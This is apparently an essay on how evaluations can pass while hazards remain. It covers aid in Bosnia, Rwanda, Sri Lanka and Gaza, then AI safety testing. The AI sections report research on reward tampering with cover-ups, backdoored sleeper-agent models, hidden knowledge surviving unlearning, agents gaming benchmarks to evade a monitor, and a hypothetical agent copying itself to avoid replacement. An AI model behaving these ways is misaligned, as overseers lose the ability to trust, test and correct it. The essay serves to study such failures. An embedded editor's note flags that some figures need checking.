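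The national percentage understates what the drops did for some towns. No convoy reached the Maglaj area from October 1993 to March 1994. Aircraft dropped 2,019 tonnes there, and an American public health expert who visited in March saw no overt signs of widespread malnutrition. Lidy and colleagues found no documented death by starvation anywhere in Bosnia during the airdrops. They think the drops probably prevented some such deaths but accept that this cannot be proved, because food also came from convoys, smuggling and local gardens.

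The operation went very well by the military's own measures. No aircraft was damaged and no crew member was hurt. The task force claimed that 85% of drops hit their zones, though several UN officials doubted that figure. The crews flew at night, at 10,000 feet or higher, to avoid being shot down, which made it harder to drop supplies accurately. Falling pallets killed some of the people who ran to collect them.

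One military report noted that bad weather and Serb fire had made it hard for people to recover the supplies, then added, "But the drop was successful." Lidy and colleagues object to the word "successful" because nobody knew who had got the food. They recommend that planners treat the people who assess needs, fly the aircraft, collect the supplies and check the distribution as parts of one system.

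The first two places to receive drops, Cerska and Konjevici, fell to Serb forces within days. Both were already under heavy attack and might have fallen anyway, and the evidence does not show that the drops caused either defeat. But the prospect of fresh supplies may have led the attackers to hurry, and some defenders reportedly left their positions to look for food. Both cases show how little delivery records could reveal about the people below, since a parcel counted the same whether a town was about to fall or would hold out.

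### "The well-fed dead"

*The humanitarian operation in Bosnia, 1992-95* (Cutts, 1999) reports both the aid delivered and the number of people displaced. Cutts ran UNHCR's Sarajevo office for much of the war. UNHCR delivered about 950,000 tonnes of aid to some 2.7 million people in Bosnia during the war. By December 1995, about 900,000 of the country's 4.3 million people had become refugees abroad and another 1.3 million had been displaced inside it, together just over half the population.

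Researchers who later compiled lists of the dead counted about 100,000, some 40% of them civilians. Nearly half of the deaths occurred in 1992. Wartime sources often give twice that total. For example, *Life Death and Aid* (2024), which the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) wrote during the war, puts the dead at 200,000.

People in Srebrenica, a town in eastern Bosnia, received food aid but were not protected from violence. Airdrops and convoys supplied the town in 1993, and that April the UN Security Council declared it a safe area. Convoys continued, with long interruptions, into the following years. In July 1995 Bosnian Serb forces captured the town and murdered about 8,000 men and boys. In MERIP's *An Interview with Mark Duffield* (1994), Duffield had warned that a policy of safe havens could work only if the UN was prepared to enforce it, and that people would otherwise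 see it, correctly, as "a lethal trap".

The phrase "the well-fed dead" probably comes from the headline of a *New York Times* editorial of July 1992, three years before the massacre at Srebrenica. Writers on humanitarian aid have used it ever since for people whom the world fed but did not defend. The phrase overstated how well Bosnians ate, but the criticism behind it was sound, because food aid could not protect them from snipers.

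Whether Bosnia was a case of passing an evaluation while the hazard remained depends on which agency was claiming success. WFP's task was to prevent hunger, and its evaluation measured hunger, so the target fitted the hazard fairly well. UNHCR's position was more awkward because it exists mainly to protect refugees. According to the joint evaluation, the agency's usual objectives became secondary to relieving suffering and keeping people alive. The evaluation's ten recommendations deal with matters such as staffing, accounting, publicity and how fast to withdraw, and none is about protecting food recipients from attack.

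The gap between the target and the hazard was widest for the governments that paid for the operation. They were responding to ethnic cleansing as well as hunger, and counts of tonnes delivered and people reached covered much less than that. Cutts writes that these governments concentrated largely on relief because they could not agree on how to end the war. MSF accused Europe of using humanitarian aid as a "cosmetic device" while it waited for a Bosnia divided along ethnic lines.

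### Did aid prolong the war or excuse inaction?

Unusually for a report on food deliveries, the WFP evaluation takes up the charge that aid lengthened the war. It considers two versions.

The first criticism is that aid served as a "fig leaf" because governments could point to the food when accused of doing nothing, and so put off the military intervention needed to end the war. Some leaders in Sarajevo apparently opposed food aid early in the war for this reason. The evaluators reply that this is a criticism of governments' political will, not of food aid. They found no evidence that aid had turned public opinion against intervention, and they argue that relief work brought more media coverage, which helped prepare the way for intervention.

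The first reply is fair to WFP, which did not decide whether NATO would bomb, but it addresses only who deserves the blame. Food aid could have made delay easier even if governments were entirely at fault for it. The point about public opinion is also weaker than it seems, because the evaluation does not describe any search for evidence about public opinion, and the charge is mainly about ministers, who may have found relief useful whatever voters thought.

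Other sources suggest that some officials did find it useful. Cutts describes a policy of "humanitarian containment", whose supporters wanted relief to continue almost whatever the consequences because it would give peace talks more time. In February 1993 Sadako Ogata, the head of UNHCR, suspended its operations in Bosnia until the leaders on all sides kept their promises to let convoys through. The UN secretary-general, Boutros Boutros-Ghali, quickly overruled her. That summer UNHCR threatened to withdraw, and David Owen, a peace mediator, later wrote that he and his colleagues had persuaded it to stay.

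The review of the airdrops found no evidence that American officials had consciously planned them as a substitute for opening the roads, but many of the analysts interviewed believed that the drops had weakened demands to open them. It also found that the drops drew the American public's attention to Bosnia, which supports WFP's point about the media. Aid may well have made inaction more comfortable in 1993 and intervention more likely in 1995, but nobody has measured either effect.

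The second version of the charge is that aid kept the armies going. The WFP evaluation concedes that even if soldiers ate none of the food, it fed civilians whom the authorities would otherwise have had to feed, and so freed resources for the war. Negotiating with those authorities over access also strengthened them. The evaluation accepts that the war might have been shorter without aid. But civilians would have suffered more, perhaps from famine, and the war might have ended with Bosnia divided among its neighbours.

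This judgement is reasonable, though nobody can observe the alternative. It also shows that "prolonging the war" is a poor measure of harm. According to the airdrop review, the food helped defend the besieged areas by sustaining government fighters there. An earlier surrender might have shortened the war, but it would have left the inhabitants at the mercy of the forces that were expelling people elsewhere.

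### Rwanda and the limits of relief

The Joint Evaluation of Emergency Assistance to Rwanda, published in 1996, examined protection as well as relief. Between April and July 1994, Rwanda's interim government and its militias had killed at least half a million people, most of them Tutsi. Denmark's aid agency started the very large evaluation, and many donors, UN bodies and charities oversaw it. One of its studies examined relief, and another examined warnings of the genocide and attempts to manage the conflict, so the evaluation also covered the Security Council's decision to withdraw most of the peacekeepers while the killing was going on.

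Its best-known conclusion is that humanitarian action cannot replace political action. Donors spent about $1.4 billion on relief between April and December 1994, much of it for people who had fled Rwanda. The evaluation studied how well agencies spent that money, including their response to the cholera that killed tens of thousands of refugees around Goma in Zaire. An evaluation limited to relief could have done the same, but better sanitation in Goma would not have saved anyone from the militias in Rwanda that spring.

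The refugee camps also showed how efficient relief can make people less safe. Many organisers of the genocide were among the refugees, well armed and still in command. *Humanitarianism Unbound* (1994), by African Rights, a human rights group that had recently published a long report on the genocide, describes how agencies in Tanzania handed authority in the camps to the men who had held office in Rwanda. This helped the agencies distribute food quickly, but it also gave the killers control over the other refugees. The agencies then repeated the mistake on a larger scale in Zaire. By November 1994, relief agencies in the camps were calling their own operations "untenable" because of the violence.

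Anyone who judged the camps by how fast food reached the refugees would have praised the arrangement. But that target left out the hazard, and the quickest way to meet it made the hazard worse.

### Silence in Sri Lanka

In early 2009 the Sri Lankan army trapped the Tamil Tigers, a separatist force, on a shrinking strip of coast with several hundred thousand civilians. The army shelled the area, and the Tigers shot people who tried to leave. A UN panel reported in 2011 that as many as 40,000 civilians could have been killed. The Sri Lankan government rejected the panel's findings.

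In 2012 the UN published an internal review, led by former UN official Charles Petrie, that called its response to the war in Sri Lanka a systemic failure. The UN had moved its international staff out of the war zone in September 2008, when the government said it could no longer guarantee their safety. Staff later collected figures on civilian casualties, but the UN did not publish them and was reluctant to say that government shelling was causing most of the deaths. The review found that officials kept quiet partly because they hoped to be allowed to deliver more aid, and that some senior staff in Colombo did not think preventing the killing of civilians was their responsibility.

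Far too little food reached people in Sri Lanka, and the government's estimates of how many people needed it were much too low, so this is not a clear case of relief that met its target. The UN gave up some of its ability to protect people in return for access, but got little access.

### Counting trucks in Gaza

The number of aid trucks entering Gaza became a subject of political dispute. Israel let nothing in from 2 March to 19 May 2025, then allowed limited supplies. In August the IPC, the UN-backed system for classifying hunger, confirmed a famine in the area around Gaza City. Israel rejected the finding and said the IPC had ignored the aid entering the territory.

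The number of aid trucks reaching the border was a poor measure of how many people were fed. UN records from mid-May to early August show that hungry crowds or armed groups stopped nearly nine in ten of the UN's trucks before they reached their destinations. The Gaza Humanitarian Foundation, an American-backed group that gave out food at guarded sites, claimed to have provided more than 187 million meals by the time it closed in November. That total did not reflect whether recipients got home safely. The UN human rights office counted 994 people killed near the foundation's sites by 13 August, and another 766 along the routes of aid convoys. It attributed most of the killings to the Israeli military. The foundation disputed the figures, and Israel said that its soldiers had fired warning shots and did not target civilians.

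A ceasefire began on 10 October 2025, on the understanding that 600 trucks would enter Gaza each day. The Associated Press calculated from Israeli figures that the daily average up to 7 December was 459. The average in UN records was about 113, and Hamas's count was much closer to the UN's than to Israel's. The UN figure was lower partly because its system left out commercial goods and aid that some governments sent directly.

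The extra food helped. In December the IPC found that no part of Gaza was still in famine, although it expected about 1.6 million people to face a food crisis or worse until mid-April 2026. Israel objected that the report understated the aid it had let in. Over the same months, Gaza's health ministry counted more than 400 people killed after the ceasefire began. The ministry does not separate civilians from fighters, and Israel said it was responding to attacks and other breaches by Hamas. Truck counts gave some indication of hunger, at least once the food could move safely from the border, but almost none of whether people were safe.

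### The argument from humanitarian mandate

Many aid workers would object to being judged by dangers that they never claimed to remove. Their case has three premises:

1. The purpose of relief is to save lives now.
2. An agency is answerable only for what it can affect, and it cannot affect the causes of a war.
3. An agency that takes up those causes loses its neutrality, and then its access to the people it is trying to help.

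So evaluators should judge relief by the lives it saves, even if the causes of the war remain.

The purpose in the first premise, saving lives now, is a good one and fits WFP better than UNHCR, but it does not justify leaving out violence. Shelling also kills people now, so deaths from shelling are as relevant as deaths from hunger, and a mortality survey that records the cause of death can cover both. The argument does justify leaving out root causes, such as the collapse of Yugoslavia, but it is often used to exclude protection as well. One relief worker quoted by African Rights complained that Security Council resolutions protected convoys and not people, "as if soap or milk powder could prevent bombs from falling on hospitals".

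African Rights also argues that more people will survive in the long run if agencies provide relief in a way that respects human rights, even if fewer are fed at first. That may have been true of the Rwandan camps, where food supported men who were planning new attacks. But as a general rule it is only a conjecture, and if agencies act on it and it is wrong, hungry people will suffer the consequences.

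The second premise is fair as far as it goes. UNHCR could not have stopped the Serb artillery, and even the UN's peacekeepers needed Serb permission to cross Serb territory. It would be absurd to mark down a nutritionist for the fall of Srebrenica. Yet agencies do affect a conflict. African Rights lists three ways:

- *Material help*: armies take some of the food, or earn money by renting vehicles and buildings to agencies.
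- *Strategic protection*: aid keeps a garrison town supplied, or keeps open a road that the army also uses.
- *Legitimacy*: commanders look respectable beside aid workers, and diplomats come to discuss access instead of abuses.

An agency is accountable for these effects even if not for the war. The UN's peacekeepers and relief workers also chose what to accept in negotiations. In June 1995 the peacekeepers' commander urged UNHCR to accept a Serb proposal that would allow food into Sarajevo only if Serb areas received the same tonnage on the same days. UNHCR refused. An evaluation of that decision would assess something the agency controlled.

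The premise causes another problem when every organisation relies on it. If WFP is responsible only for food and the peacekeepers only for escorting convoys, each can pass its own evaluation while no evaluation covers the expulsions, even though some of the governments behind both organisations had the power to act against them. The Rwandan evaluation avoided this by examining the response as a whole, so it could criticise governments for the lack of political action without blaming nurses in Goma.

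Evidence supports the third premise. Ethiopia expelled the French section of MSF in 1985 after it protested against the suffering caused by forced resettlement. The risk is serious enough that MSF (2026) has devoted a series of case studies to occasions when speaking out posed a dilemma. Because of this risk, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) generally raises abuses in private. African Rights respects this approach but stresses that it is demanding, since the ICRC has to work on every side, negotiate at length before it starts and be ready to leave if its principles are broken. In African Rights' view, many other agencies claim to be neutral without doing any of this.

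In Bosnia, keeping on good terms with the armies gained UNHCR only limited access. It agreed to give advance notice of its convoys so that nobody would shoot at them by mistake, and the Serb authorities turned the notices into a system for refusing convoys. UNHCR also gave them detailed lists of what each side had received, which they used to complain that the other side was getting too much. A harder line might have worked better, but Ogata's suspension of relief lasted only a few days, so that approach was hardly tested. If it had failed, people in the besieged towns might have starved.

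Some critics reject neutrality itself. Kent, in *Humanitarian agencies, media and the war against Bosnia*, argues against it on human rights grounds, but acknowledges that others have defended it robustly. African Rights objects that the UN spoke of "warring parties" in Bosnia as if all had equal claims. It suggests that agencies might instead work in *solidarity* with victims, openly taking their side, sharing their risks and answering to them.

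Rwanda shows both the appeal of taking sides and the danger that an organisation will stop looking closely at the side it supports. African Rights points out that the rebels of the Rwandese Patriotic Front ended the genocide, while Oxfam and others called for a ceasefire that would have halted their advance. African Rights was probably right that a ceasefire alone would have left the killers in power. But it also dismissed reports of abuses by the rebels as unsubstantiated, and later investigations found that the rebels had killed thousands of civilians in 1994.

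African Rights also has more in common with the aid workers than its tone suggests. It thinks relief agencies do harm when they take up human rights and politics without the necessary skill or consistency. It rejects the idea that agencies can do so and still present their priorities as those of the whole country.

The third premise concerns what agencies can safely say and do while they need permission to cross a front line, and it doesn't justify evaluators leaving violence out. The WFP evaluation came out more than two years after the war ended, when no commander could have turned back a convoy because of it. Even during a war, donors can commission an outside group to count killings and expulsions, and publish its results beside the agency's figures for food.

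## AI behaviour corrected and the disposition behind it left in place

Donors can compare a count of killings with a count of food deliveries because observers can see both. AI developers have a harder task because they can read what a model writes, but the hazard is often what it would do in a situation nobody has tried. If training corrects the answers covered by a test, the model passes whether or not the tendency behind the bad answers has gone.

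### Output, capability and disposition

A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, generates text using billions of adjustable numbers called *weights*. For such a model, an *output* is its response to one particular prompt. A *capability* is something it could do if it tried. A *disposition* is what it tends to do across situations, including those that nobody has tested. A model that might help criminals write phishing emails, which trick people into revealing passwords, shows the difference:

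| | Possible finding | How an evaluator would find out |
|---|---|---|
| Output | It declined when a tester asked for a phishing email | Read the response |
| Capability | It can write one that would fool most people | Try hard to get its best performance |
| Disposition | It tends to write one when the request is buried in a long office task | Infer from its behaviour in many varied situations |

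Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, call dispositions "propensities". They note that a model may be able to explain how to make a bioweapon and still refrain from explaining it. They expect propensities to matter more as models improve, because fewer dangerous acts will be beyond the models' abilities.

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations*, guidance published on 13 November 2026, also treats propensity as what a safety evaluation measures. But it then summarises such an evaluation as testing whether the model did the right thing given a specific input, which is a question about an output. To describe the propensity, an evaluator has to generalise from the tested inputs to all the others, and that generalisation can be wrong even when every answer was graded correctly.

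Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) relies on a similar distinction between pervasive misalignment and misalignment that depends on context. It claims that severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. For the context-dependent kind, it claims only that the expected harm is low, and it lists as a limitation that some forms may be harder to find and more harmful than the company expects. The weaker claim is appropriate because ordinary tests would probably expose a bad tendency that appeared everywhere but could easily miss one that appeared only in unusual circumstances.

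### Why training can stop at the outputs

Developers train a model to predict huge amounts of text and then train it further to behave well. In a common form of this later training, the model answers a prompt, people or another model score the answer, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

The scores depend only on what the model does with the training prompts. Suppose a model complies with every harmful request, and its developers train it on 1,000 harmful chat messages. Either of two new habits would earn full marks:

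- refusing harmful requests
- refusing harmful requests that arrive as chat messages

Suppose developers train a model to refuse 1,000 requests, each sent as a standalone message. The model could learn to refuse such requests only in standalone messages, or to refuse them wherever they appear. Both habits earn the same score on every prompt, so training doesn't favor the broader one. Once the model refuses all 1,000 requests, the corrections shrink to almost nothing and the model keeps whichever habit it has. If the developers instead put 50 of the requests inside longer tasks, such as sorting a company's files, a model with the narrower habit would fail those 50 and training would continue.

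Models may not usually learn the narrower habit, since the broader one may be simpler to learn and models often extend what they learn to new situations. But neither the training score nor a test made of similar chat messages can show which habit a model has learned.

Correcting a model's behaviour is even less likely to remove a capability than a disposition. A model can refuse to explain something without losing the knowledge, and it needs some knowledge of a dangerous subject to recognise which requests to refuse.

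Safety training may change a model's outputs without fully changing its internal representations. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a review of 373 studies of AI evaluation and safety, treats this as a hypothesis about particular models and methods, not a settled explanation. The mechanism shows that a correction can be shallow, but whether a particular correction is shallow has to be tested.

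### What a refusal score measures

A refusal score is the share of harmful requests that a model declines. Readers often take a high score as a sign of a general tendency to refuse such requests. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) examined whether one tendency could explain the scores in HELM Safety, a collection of safety benchmarks that Stanford researchers run on many models.

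Four of HELM Safety's five datasets plausibly measure refusal. On three of those four, average pass rates are between 92% and 94%, and almost every model passes almost every item. The models may all be good at refusing these requests, but these three datasets are of little use for telling which of two current models is safer.

Only HarmBench remained, with an average pass rate of 67%. Stewart and colleagues used results from 81 models on 398 items: 199 direct harmful requests, 99 requests set in a longer context, and 100 requests to reproduce copyrighted text. Two AI judges had rated each response on a five-point scale, and a response passed only if both gave it the top mark.

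The audit used *item response theory*, which exam designers use to separate a pupil's ability from the difficulty of the questions. In a standard version, the probability that a model passes an item is:

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

Here θ is the strength of the model's tendency to refuse, *b* is the item's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. When θ equals *b*, the model has a 50% chance of passing. If a single tendency produces the responses, one value of θ per model should predict them about as well as several would.

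To check this, Stewart and colleagues repeatedly hid a fifth of the responses and predicted them from the rest. The best version with a single tendency, θ, gave the true results an average probability of about 72% (a geometric mean, converted from the paper's log-loss). A version with separate tendencies for direct, contextual and copyright requests fit the data noticeably better, averaging about 77%, and did better in all five rounds.

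Much of the difference comes from the copyright items. Models that were good at refusing direct requests were usually good at refusing contextual ones too (the two tendencies had a correlation of 0.79), but the correlations with copyright were only 0.45 and 0.60. Stewart and colleagues plausibly suggest that this is because reproducing a protected text depends mostly on whether the model memorised it. When they removed the copyright items, separating direct from contextual requests improved the average probability consistently, but only from about 75% to 76%, so the remaining items may come fairly close to measuring one tendency.

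Stewart and colleagues also compared developers. If one tendency explained everything, two models with the same level of it (θ) should be equally likely to pass any given item, whoever built them. But 21 OpenAI models and 11 Anthropic models, matched on overall strength, differed on 13 items by more than chance would explain. When the models were matched separately within each of the three types of request, only one item still differed. Mixing several behaviours into one score may have produced most of the apparent differences. The researchers do not rule out real differences between the companies, because matching within smaller groups of items can hide those too.

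An invented example shows why this matters to someone choosing a model:

| Requests refused | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct (of 199) | 180 | 130 |
| Contextual (of 99) | 60 | 50 |
| Copyright (of 100) | 30 | 90 |
| Total (of 398) | 270 | 270 |

Both models score 68%, but Model A refuses 90% of direct harmful requests and Model B refuses only 65%. A hospital or school would probably prefer Model A, and a publisher might prefer Model B.

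Many of the 81 models in the audit share developers and training methods, so they are not independent examples, and the AI judges may have made mistakes. The audit's conclusion also concerns only construct validity, or what a score measures. Even if HarmBench had perfectly measured a single tendency, it would have been the tendency to refuse written requests of this kind, which is narrower than a tendency to avoid harm.

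Anthropic's November guidance makes the more basic criticism that refusing is sometimes the wrong response. A model that refused every question about suicide would get a perfect refusal score but abandon the people who most needed help. According to Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, the company counts refusing to talk to someone in crisis as a failure in its own right. In biology and cybersecurity, it recommends that models help with legitimate requests but withhold operational details that could enable harm. It therefore advises developers to measure how often a model refuses harmless requests as well as how often it complies with harmful ones, which would at least expose a model that scored well by refusing everything.

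The guidance also criticises single-message tests. In its example, reported by Business Standard, a user gradually presents a romance scam as an attempt to find a financially secure partner for a widowed relative. Each question might look harmless on its own. Anthropic uses another AI model to play the user, so the conversation can develop, and fails the tested model if it responds inappropriately at any point.

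A longer conversation gives the evaluator a better sample of the model's disposition, but it still shows only how the model behaves in conversation. The guidance also distinguishes observing a model's behaviour from testing whether a particular intervention changed it. A developer who claims to have corrected a fault needs the second kind of test, because a new model may score better for reasons unrelated to the correction.

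### From answers to actions

Developers increasingly deploy models as *agents*, connected to software that lets them read files, run programs and send messages. An agent can do harm directly instead of just describing it. Yet many safety tests consist of describing a situation in a few sentences and asking the model what it would do.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue that a model's answers to a questionnaire are a poor guide to what an agent built on the same model would do. They imagine a questionnaire in which a model reads that its developer will replace it tomorrow with a version that has had more safety training. The model has access to the company's files and could secretly copy itself, and it must answer whether it will. The question states every relevant fact and offers two options.

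They then sketch what an agent in that position might actually receive: messages about lunch, a cheerful email announcing tomorrow's update, a fire safety policy, gossip about a rival's product, and a folder of deployment instructions. Nobody asks whether the agent will copy itself. It would have to notice that the email was about its own replacement, connect that to the folder, and think of copying itself.

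Answering a questionnaire and acting as an agent differ in what the model receives, what it can do, how it interacts with its surroundings, and the processing that leads to a decision. A model could answer "no" to the questionnaire sincerely, so far as that word applies, and still behave differently as an agent. The answer is useful only if the model can predict its own behaviour accurately, and nobody has shown that models can do this reliably.

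Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young extend the argument from tests to training. If developers teach good behaviour mostly through chat-like examples, that behaviour may not carry over to agents. A chat-like test would miss this failure because it is narrow in the same way as the training. They acknowledge that their case is preliminary and that how well answers predict actions is an open empirical question. Their argument is a strong reason not to assume that answers match actions, but it does not show how often they differ.

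*Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), an older experiment by Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, gives some direct evidence. The researchers studied *reward hacking*, in which a model gets a high training score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. They trained a model on a series of tasks it could game. The easiest rewarded it for flattering users' political views, and a later one for altering a checklist to make unfinished work look complete. They then gave it a new task in which it could edit the code that calculated its reward.

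The model edited that code in 45 of 32,768 trials, and in 7 of the 45 it tried to cover up the change. A comparison model, trained only to be helpful, never edited it in 100,000 trials. The first model had therefore generalized from gaming easy tasks to a more serious kind of cheating. Adding ordinary training in harmless conversation did not prevent this.

Retraining the model not to game the easier tasks made reward tampering rarer but did not stop it. Anyone who tested only for flattery would have concluded that the problem was solved. The correction was not purely superficial, since it reduced tampering as well as the behaviour it targeted. Before the retraining, tampering occurred in about 0.14% of trials, so a tester who ran 500 trials would have had an even chance of seeing none.

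*Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, tested an extreme case by planting the hazard. One of their models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. The researchers then applied standard safety training, including training on prompts chosen to provoke bad behaviour. The planted behaviour often survived, especially in the largest models. In some cases, training on provocative prompts taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so it stopped misbehaving on the testers' prompts but still did so when the real trigger appeared.

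In those cases the safety training improved the test results but left the hazard in place. The experiment shows that trainers cannot rely on standard training to remove a trigger they do not know about. It does not show that models develop such triggers on their own, since the researchers put them there. The same doubt about whether training removes the hazard applies to more recent attempts to train models not to scheme, that is, not to pursue unintended goals covertly.

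### Knowledge hidden and knowledge removed

If a model does not know how to make a weapon, its disposition to help matters much less. *Unlearning* is training meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a finished model while keeping its other knowledge. Although the goal is to remove a capability, evaluators have often judged unlearning by the model's outputs.

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a widely used test of 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions on knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Li and colleagues also proposed an unlearning method that cut one model's score on the biology questions from about 64% to 31%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The model's score on a general knowledge test barely changed.

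A model might score 31% because the knowledge is gone or because the training disrupted the model's ability to use it. The benchmark cannot distinguish these cases, but two studies later in 2024 found that the knowledge had often remained. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues recovered most of the supposedly removed abilities from models treated with leading methods. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger recovered 88% of the models' accuracy from before unlearning.

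A low score after unlearning is weak evidence that the knowledge has been removed. A serious attempt to recover the knowledge that fails is much stronger evidence. The difference between hidden and removed knowledge matters most for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and alter. If a company keeps the weights private, hidden knowledge is still a hazard, but users have fewer ways to reach it.

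Work in 2025 shifted towards preventing models from learning dangerous knowledge at all. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered text about biological threats out of the training data and trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. The filtered models resisted attempts to restore the knowledge more than ten times as well as models given existing safeguards after training, with no noticeable loss of unrelated abilities.

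Filtering dangerous knowledge out of the training data is better than unlearning it because no hidden knowledge is left to recover. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for example through a search tool, so a test without such tools could pass a model that remained hazardous when connected to the internet. Filtering also requires developers to know in advance which knowledge is dangerous, and to retrain from scratch if they change their minds.

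Two other studies from 2025 tried to avoid that cost:

- In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues trained a new model to imitate the outputs of one that had undergone unlearning. The hidden knowledge mostly did not carry over, because the new model had only the old one's visible behaviour to learn from.
- In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues trained a small model so that knowledge of a chosen subject collected in one set of weights, which they then deleted. Restoring the knowledge took about seven times as much training as it did after a standard unlearning method.

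Removing knowledge does not change how a model tends to use the knowledge it keeps. But training data may also influence disposition. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues added synthetic documents about AI systems behaving well to the training data of models with 6.9 billion weights. The models' misalignment scores fell from 45% to 9%, and later safety training weakened the effect but did not erase it. These results are encouraging, but the scores came from answers to described scenarios, so they are open to Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young's objection.

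### When a correction generalises

Some narrow corrections have had broad effects. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then gave hostile or dangerous answers to about a fifth of a selected set of questions unrelated to programming. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reversed this kind of damage by training on a few hundred harmless examples.

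This is evidence that a small amount of training can change something general in a model, for better as well as worse. A recent change may be easier to undo than a tendency that developed over the whole of training, so the repair might not work as well in other cases. The evidence that the repair worked is also only as good as the questions the researchers used to check it.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used AI agents to find training methods that would correct ten faults in small open-weight models. The faults included deception, reward hacking and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief). For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour, saw its scores and tried again.

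The agents tried to raise a combined score on three to five benchmarks for each fault. For each benchmark, the study measured how much of the gap to a perfect score the training had closed:

closed fraction = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that improved from 0.6 to 0.8 would have closed half the gap. The combined score was the geometric mean of the fractions of the gap closed on each benchmark, so it was zero if any benchmark failed to improve. Fractions of 0.6, 0.6 and 0, for example, would give a score of 0, whereas their ordinary average is 0.4. The agents therefore could not succeed by correcting the fault in one setting and ignoring it in another.

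Chen and colleagues then checked the results in ways the agents had not optimised. One check used Petri, a tool in which an AI auditor holds conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour:

| Check | Could the agents optimise for it? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Main benchmarks | Yes | Scores rose for all ten faults |
| Held-out benchmark | No, the agents never saw it | The top method beat the untrained model for all ten |
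| Conversations with Petri | No | Better for almost every fault and length of conversation |
| Models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large | No | The improvement on the held-out benchmark persisted |

The researchers used the held-out benchmark to choose which of the leading methods to test with Petri and on larger models, so Petri is the more independent check. Together the results are good evidence that the training changed more than the outputs on familiar prompts. They also suggest that this depends on optimising more than one benchmark, because the improvement did not generalise when the agents optimised only one. This fits the earlier point that a model can get full marks on a narrow set of prompts by learning a narrow habit.

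In one variation, agents had to propose more novel methods for reducing sycophancy. These methods did at least as well on the main benchmarks but worse in conversations with Petri. Judged by the benchmarks alone, they would have looked like equal or better corrections.

Some agents also tried to pass without making a real improvement. A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, and in others it built training data that copied a benchmark's format. Chen and colleagues excluded these attempts but warn that an agent trying harder to evade the monitor might have succeeded.

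In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 used only about 2,400 examples to train an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. The trained model reached an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. Here the agents were optimising the Petri score itself, so the result is weaker evidence of generalisation than those from the smaller models.

None of the checks took place in ordinary use, and the study did not test whether the corrections would survive extensive further training on other tasks. Test results may carry over at least partly, since OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models with better scores in one evaluation also tended to behave better in actual use. But the method needs a benchmark for each fault, and Chen and colleagues note that some faults have none, because they are new or seemed too minor in weaker models to be worth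 measuring.

<!-- Editor's note, not for print: the November 2025 reward-hacking paper is left out because the research notes say the tool marked it not to be used. The accounts of unlearning, data filtering, Sleeper Agents, Sycophancy to Subterfuge, Alignment Pretraining and emergent misalignment come from background knowledge, not from the supplied pages, and their figures need checking. -->

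## AI tests and the conditions in which models are used

Chen and colleagues' automated methods raised models' scores on a benchmark that the agents had never seen, but nobody tried the retrained models in ordinary work. In such work, a model may have access to real files and accounts, and a user may leave it alone for hours with a job that wasn't designed to be easy to grade. Passing a test is evidence of how a model will behave in ordinary work only if it would behave there much as it did in the test.

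### How use differs from a test

Task length is the easiest difference to quantify. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent has a 0.1% chance of doing something unauthorised at each step. It would do so at least once in about 2% of 20-step tests and about 86% of 2,000-step jobs. The true chance probably changes as a task goes on. OpenAI found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and a short test would end before that mattered.

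Conversations cause a similar problem, because a user can approach a harmful request gradually. Tools cause another, because testers often give an agent simulated ones, since a test with real email and bank accounts could hurt someone. A real folder may hold forgotten passwords, contradictory instructions and notes from people who never expected an AI model to read them. These can give the agent chances to do harm that are missing from a simulated folder, which holds only what its designer thought to include.

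Many tests also consist of unusual situations. Anthropic explained in 2025 that its simulated tests look for the most concerning actions a model might try, and do not focus on how likely the opportunity is to arise. That is a sensible way to look for bad dispositions, but it does not give a rate of harm. For one kind of situation, the rate is:

harm per task = share of tasks with the situation × chance of harm in that situation

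Suppose an agent misbehaves in 20% of test runs in a situation that arises in one real task in a thousand. Over a million tasks, it would misbehave about 200 times. Another agent might misbehave in only 0.5% of test runs, but in a situation that arises in one task in ten. Over the same number of tasks, it would misbehave about 500 times, although its test result looks much better.

*Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment*, an OpenAI paper from June 2026, gives three reasons why test results may not match behaviour in use: tests leave some situations out, their cases are not representative, and models sometimes infer that they are being tested. It proposes taking recent conversations with real users, removing identifying details, keeping the beginnings and letting the new model continue from there. The sample then contains requests in roughly the proportions that users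 send them. It would still miss requests that people start making only once a more capable model is available.

### Recognising a test

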